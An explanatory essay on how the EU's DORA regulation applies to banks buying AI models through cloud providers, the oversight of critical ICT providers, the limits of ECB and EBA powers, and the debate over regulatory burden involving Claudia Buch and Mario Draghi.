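Buch thinks DORA already suits the new threat. In the July 2026 letter, she wrote that DORA's requirements "remain highly relevant and valid", and she asked for the banks' action plans on that basis. Five days earlier, in *Hearing of the Committee on Economic and Monetary Affairs*, Buch (2026) told the European Parliament that DORA had established oversight of critical providers and required banks to manage the related risks. She criticised the banks rather than the law, for how they had implemented basic security measures such as scanning for vulnerabilities and dividing up networks.

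"Relevant and valid" is a weaker claim than "sufficient". Most of DORA sets duties for banks, which the ECB can enforce. A smaller part covers the providers themselves. The ECB has a minor role in that part, and the authorities in charge of it have limited powers.

### A bank's duties when it buys an AI model

A bank might use a language model to flag suspicious payments, buying access through its cloud provider even though another company developed the model. Under the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2022/2554* (2022), the formal text of DORA, this is an ICT service like any other, so DORA applies without special rules for AI.

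The bank has to do more if the model supports a "critical or important function", roughly one whose disruption would seriously harm the bank's finances, services or legal compliance. Fraud screening very likely qualifies. Buch told the Parliament that over 40% of banks consider at least one AI use highly relevant to their business. That is not the legal test, but it suggests that many banks have to determine whether their AI supports such a function.

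Before signing a contract, the bank has to check for concentration risk. It asks whether the provider would be hard to replace and whether it already relies on the same provider, or a connected one, for other critical services, such as a payment system that runs on the same cloud. DORA requires the bank to weigh the costs and benefits of the alternatives, but the bank can still go ahead, because DORA sets no limit on how much it may buy from one company.

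The contract has to cover where the provider processes data, whether it may subcontract, what level of service it promises and when the bank can leave. For a critical function, it must also:

- give the bank and its supervisors rights to inspect and audit the provider;
- oblige the provider to test its contingency plans and take part in the bank's advanced security tests;
- keep the service running for a transition period if the bank leaves.

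The provider must also warn the bank of developments that could seriously affect the provider's ability to meet the agreed service levels. This protects the bank less with AI than with ordinary software, because a new version of the model could respond as quickly and reliably as the old one, and so meet every service level, yet flag different payments. DORA does not mention model versions, so a careful bank would negotiate for notice before the developer retires the version the bank tested.

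The bank then records the contract in its register of ICT contracts, which supervisors collect. For critical functions, the register must also list the subcontractors that underpin the service.

Once the model is running, the bank's management body is ultimately responsible for the risk. The bank must know which of its systems depend on the model, monitor them, keep backups and plan how to carry on without it. If the model fails and the incident counts as major, the bank must send a first report within four hours of classifying it as such, and no later than 24 hours after becoming aware of it. A fuller report is due within another 72 hours and a final one about a month later. Large banks report to their national authority, which passes the report to the ECB.

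Banks must test the systems behind critical functions at least once a year. Banks that the authorities select must also undergo threat-led penetration tests, usually every three years, in which testers imitate real attackers against live systems. The first cycle of these tests has begun and more than 80 banking groups have received notice, according to Eurofi's *Cyber and digital operational resilience* (2026), a set of articles from a European forum on financial regulation.

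Finally, the bank needs a tested exit plan for the model. It could switch to another model or go back to a simpler set of fraud rules. An exit plan does not replace a continuity plan, because a plan to move to another cloud over 18 months does not help during an outage.

The ECB explained how it interprets these duties in its July 2025 guide on outsourcing cloud services. The guide covers backups, data security, exit plans and monitoring, and it encourages banks to prepare for losing a cloud service without the provider's cooperation. Like the July letter, the guide isn't binding. In July 2026 Buch said the ECB was reviewing its supervisory guides, clarifying "where needed" that they are non-binding and withdrawing those that newer ones had replaced.

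### Who oversees the providers

The European Banking Authority (EBA) and its EU counterparts for insurance and pensions (EIOPA) and for securities markets (ESMA) designate critical third-party providers. According to ESMA's *The European Supervisory Authorities designate critical ICT third-party providers* (2025), the three agencies first used the registers to see who supplies whom. They then worked with national and EU supervisors to assess the providers, and gave those they considered critical a chance to object.

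The European Union's *Article 31 Designation of critical ICT third-party service providers* (2022) bases its criteria on the harm a provider's failure would do, not on its size as such. The agencies consider how many financial firms depend on the provider, how important those firms are, whether they use it for critical functions and how easily they could replace it. They also count reliance through a subcontractor, so a company can be critical to banks that have never signed a contract with it.

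The provider's Lead Overseer is whichever of the three agencies is responsible for the financial firms that hold the largest share of assets among the provider's customers. The EBA would therefore usually oversee a cloud company that mainly serves big banks.

The ECB sits as an observer on the Oversight Forum, the committee that prepares the agencies' decisions, and as the supervisor of the largest banks it can supply staff to the teams that examine providers. It does not designate providers or lead their oversight, so it would be wrong to say that the ECB, or Buch herself, will supervise Amazon.

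### The list has cloud companies but no OpenAI or Anthropic

The agencies designated 19 providers in November 2025. The list includes Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud, Microsoft, IBM, Oracle and SAP. It also extends well beyond cloud and software companies, to Bloomberg, the telecoms companies Orange and Deutsche Telekom, the data centre operator Equinix, and IT services firms such as Accenture and Tata Consultancy Services.

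Specialist model developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic were still not on the list of critical providers in early December 2026, according to Business Quarter's *European regulators consider direct AI supervision* (2026). At a conference in Paris on 2 December, officials indicated that such companies would probably meet the criteria in future. Marc Andries, who directs the three agencies' joint oversight work, indicated that AI companies had expressed interest in joining, but there is no timetable.

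DORA lets a provider ask to be designated as critical. Designation could help an AI company sell to cautious banks, but the company would also have to pay oversight fees and accept inspections.

The regime covers some companies that develop models, though no specialist developers. Google sells its own Gemini models through Google Cloud, and Microsoft and Amazon also develop models. But ESMA describes the aim of oversight as sound management of ICT risk. That clearly covers whether the service stays up and keeps data safe. It is less clear that examiners would check whether a model has become worse at spotting fraud.

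### What an overseer can do

The Lead Overseer can demand documents, question staff and inspect premises. Morgan Lewis' *DORA EU regulators announce list of critical ICT third party providers* (2025) notes that overseers can assess a provider's procedures for incident reporting, subcontracting and security. They can then make recommendations, including on the roll-out of patches, which DORA specifically mentions. In some cases they can recommend that a provider not use a particular subcontractor outside the EU for critical functions.

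The provider does not have to follow a recommendation, but it has 60 days to say that it will or explain why it won't. If it does not answer or gives a poor explanation, the overseer discloses this publicly.

Under DORA, an overseer can fine a technology provider that withholds information, obstructs an inspection or fails to report on what it has done about recommendations. However, it cannot fine a provider for rejecting a recommendation, such as one to patch software faster.

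A company that obstructs its overseer can be fined up to 1% of its average daily worldwide turnover for each day, for up to six months, which is enough to give it a reason to respond to the EBA. With annual turnover of €365 billion, the fine could reach €10 million a day and about €1.8 billion in total, or 0.5% of a year's turnover.

Supervisors exercise their stronger power through the banks. They tell banks about the risks an overseer has found and check what the banks are doing about them. If a bank does too little, its supervisor can, as a last resort, order it to stop using the service until the provider has dealt with the risks, or to end the contract. The ECB is the supervisor for significant institutions.

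### Where these powers run out

Supervisors can credibly threaten to order a bank to suspend a service only if the bank can manage without that service. The ECB could reasonably tell a bank to stop using a fraud model if older fraud rules can take over, but it could hardly tell the bank to leave the cloud that runs its payments, because this would cause the outage that supervisors want to prevent. Providers know this too, so DORA's strongest power has the least force against the providers banks depend on most. A public dispute with its overseer would still embarrass such a provider, because it sells reliability.

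In November 2026 the ECB recommended that financial firms prepare fallbacks across several providers and regions, according to Paperjam's *La BCE alerte sur la dépendance aux géants de l’IA* ("The ECB warns about dependence on the AI giants"). Banks can do this for some services. More substitutes would help, but DORA can't create alternatives for a service that has only one provider.

The bank in the example has audit rights against its cloud provider and can insist that the provider pass similar terms down to its subcontractors, but those terms may not reach the model developer. If the cloud provider runs a licensed copy of the model on its own machines, one could argue that the developer is a licensor rather than a subcontractor. The developer might then not appear in the bank's register. Since the agencies use the registers to decide which providers are critical, they could underestimate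 how many banks depend on that developer. Designating the developer as critical would give an overseer direct access to it, but the agencies would first have to notice that it qualifies.

The overseer's powers are also weaker outside the EU. Banks may use a critical provider from outside the EU only if the provider sets up an EU subsidiary within 12 months of being designated critical, but its engineers and important decisions may stay in the United States. To inspect premises there, the overseer needs the company's consent and must notify the American authorities, who can object. Clancy and Pielichata (2026), in *Risk managers question US reach of Dora third-party list*, report that regulators' control over cloud providers could remain limited even though the list includes some EU subsidiaries. The three agencies signed a cooperation agreement with the British authorities in January 2026,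 which is useful but does not help much with overseeing providers based in the United States.

Buch has acknowledged parts of this. When she warned in 2024 about relying on a limited number of providers, she accepted that the failure of one could be a systemic problem. She asked banks for "adequate supply chain assurance" in the letter, recognising that risk can come from further down the chain. In July 2026 she told the Parliament that attackers could target the cloud services, telecoms networks and electricity supplies that banks depend on.

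Buch does not mention in either the letter or the July statement that providers may reject recommendations. She also does not discuss what a bank should do if it cannot replace a provider, or the model developers that supply banks through a cloud company. She cannot change the EBA's powers over Microsoft, and a letter to bank chief executives would be an odd place to complain about them. Still, the omissions matter for her claim about DORA. She has good grounds for calling the duties on banks relevant, but showing that the oversight of providers is strong enough would take a separate argument, which she does not make in either text.

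Patrick Montagner, an ECB representative on the Supervisory Board, said in *Encouraging innovation, managing risks* (2026) that generative AI models often come from "just a handful of major non-EU providers", which exposes banks to geopolitical risk. He called high reliance on such providers a weak spot.

### The dispute over regulatory burden

Some people worry that DORA is too weak, but many firms complain that it is too much work. In October 2026 the EU's financial services commissioner, Maria Luís Albuquerque, met financial firms, consumer groups and others to discuss how the law was working. She called DORA and the EU's crypto-asset rules "essential" but said they must "work well in practice", according to The Brussels Times' *EU assesses crypto and cyber resilience laws amid calls for improvement* (2026).

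Mario Draghi, a former ECB President, made the best-known case for lighter rules in *The future of European competitiveness*, his 2024 report for the European Commission. He argued that the EU claims to favour innovation but keeps adding burdens on companies, and that these burdens are especially costly for small firms and self-defeating in digital industries. He counted around 100 EU laws focused on technology and reported that more than 60% of EU companies see regulation as an obstacle to investment. His argument was about European regulation in general, and he did not call for the repeal of DORA.

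The argument is quite strong when applied to DORA. Much of the cost of checking a provider, negotiating a contract and writing an exit plan is the same whether the bank has a thousand staff or a hundred thousand. DORA requires supervisors to take a firm's size into account, but a small bank still has to ask a global cloud company for audit rights. The process also takes time. If a bank needs nine months to approve an AI tool, the developer may have replaced the model by then.

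The critics could go further and argue that too much regulation makes banks less safe. If a bank takes nine months to approve a tool for finding flaws in its own software, those flaws stay open in the meantime, while attackers can use similar tools without waiting for approval. The ECB accepted a small part of this argument when it postponed its IT questionnaire to free up staff for security work.

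In a speech on 9 December 2025, Buch said that deregulation and "de-supervision" were "not the right paths to take" and would weaken resilience when banks needed it most. She called resilience and growth "two sides of the same coin". In July, she had told the Parliament that lowering banks' resilience was "a dangerous road to go down", according to Agence Europe's *Claudia Buch warns against simplification that would lead to weakening of rules*.

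Buch's evidence is mostly about capital. She cited research finding that stronger capital and liquidity requirements have not held back lending in the long run, and that the benefits of the reforms after the financial crisis clearly outweigh their costs. This is a good answer to a bank that wants to hold less capital, but it is weak evidence on whether a register of ICT contracts is worth the trouble. The costs of capital requirements are a poor guide to the costs of DORA, because capital requirements affect how a bank funds itself, whereas DORA takes up the time of engineers, lawyers and procurement staff.

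Buch also said that decisions to change rules should rest on sound empirical evidence, not anecdotes. That standard is sensible, but it favours existing rules. DORA had applied for less than a year when she gave the speech, so nobody could yet have shown whether it was working. The Commission has to review the law by January 2028, which should give both sides better evidence.

Montagner offers a different defence, which applies more directly to DORA. He acknowledges the critics' concern, suggesting that the greatest risk to European banks may be "the innovations they fail to pursue", but argues that regulation enables innovation by giving banks and supervisors a common language for risk. DORA replaced differing national rules on incident reporting with a single framework, making patterns easier to spot across borders. The registers show which providers banks depend on.

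There is some support for this. Eurofi's *Cyber and digital operational resilience* (2026), a summary of a March 2026 seminar, records an official saying that 38% of the major incidents banks reported were related to changes to their IT systems. That is useful to know when banks are under pressure to install patches faster, and it would be harder to find out if each country counted incidents differently. A bank operating in ten countries also benefits from one set of rules. But the case for a common language doesn't settle how demanding the rules should be, since Europe could have had a common register with half as many fields.

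Buch partly agrees with the critics. She backs simpler procedures as long as the standards stay the same. The ECB's reforms are meant to speed up decisions, reduce overlapping requests for information and lower compliance costs, and in July 2026 she promised lighter supervision and reporting for small, simple banks. In its November overview, the ECB also supports "streamlining regulation" while safeguarding resilience.

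DORA's procedures are often the substance of its rules, so simplifying a procedure can weaken the rule. Cutting the list of subcontractors from the register, for example, would save banks a good deal of work, but it would also make it harder for the agencies to discover that forty banks depend on the same AI developer. Duplicate reporting is a better target for simplification. If hackers steal customer data, a bank may have to report the same attack to its financial supervisor under DORA and to a data protection authority under privacy law, with different forms and deadlines. Supervisors would still get the information they need if the bank could file one report for both.
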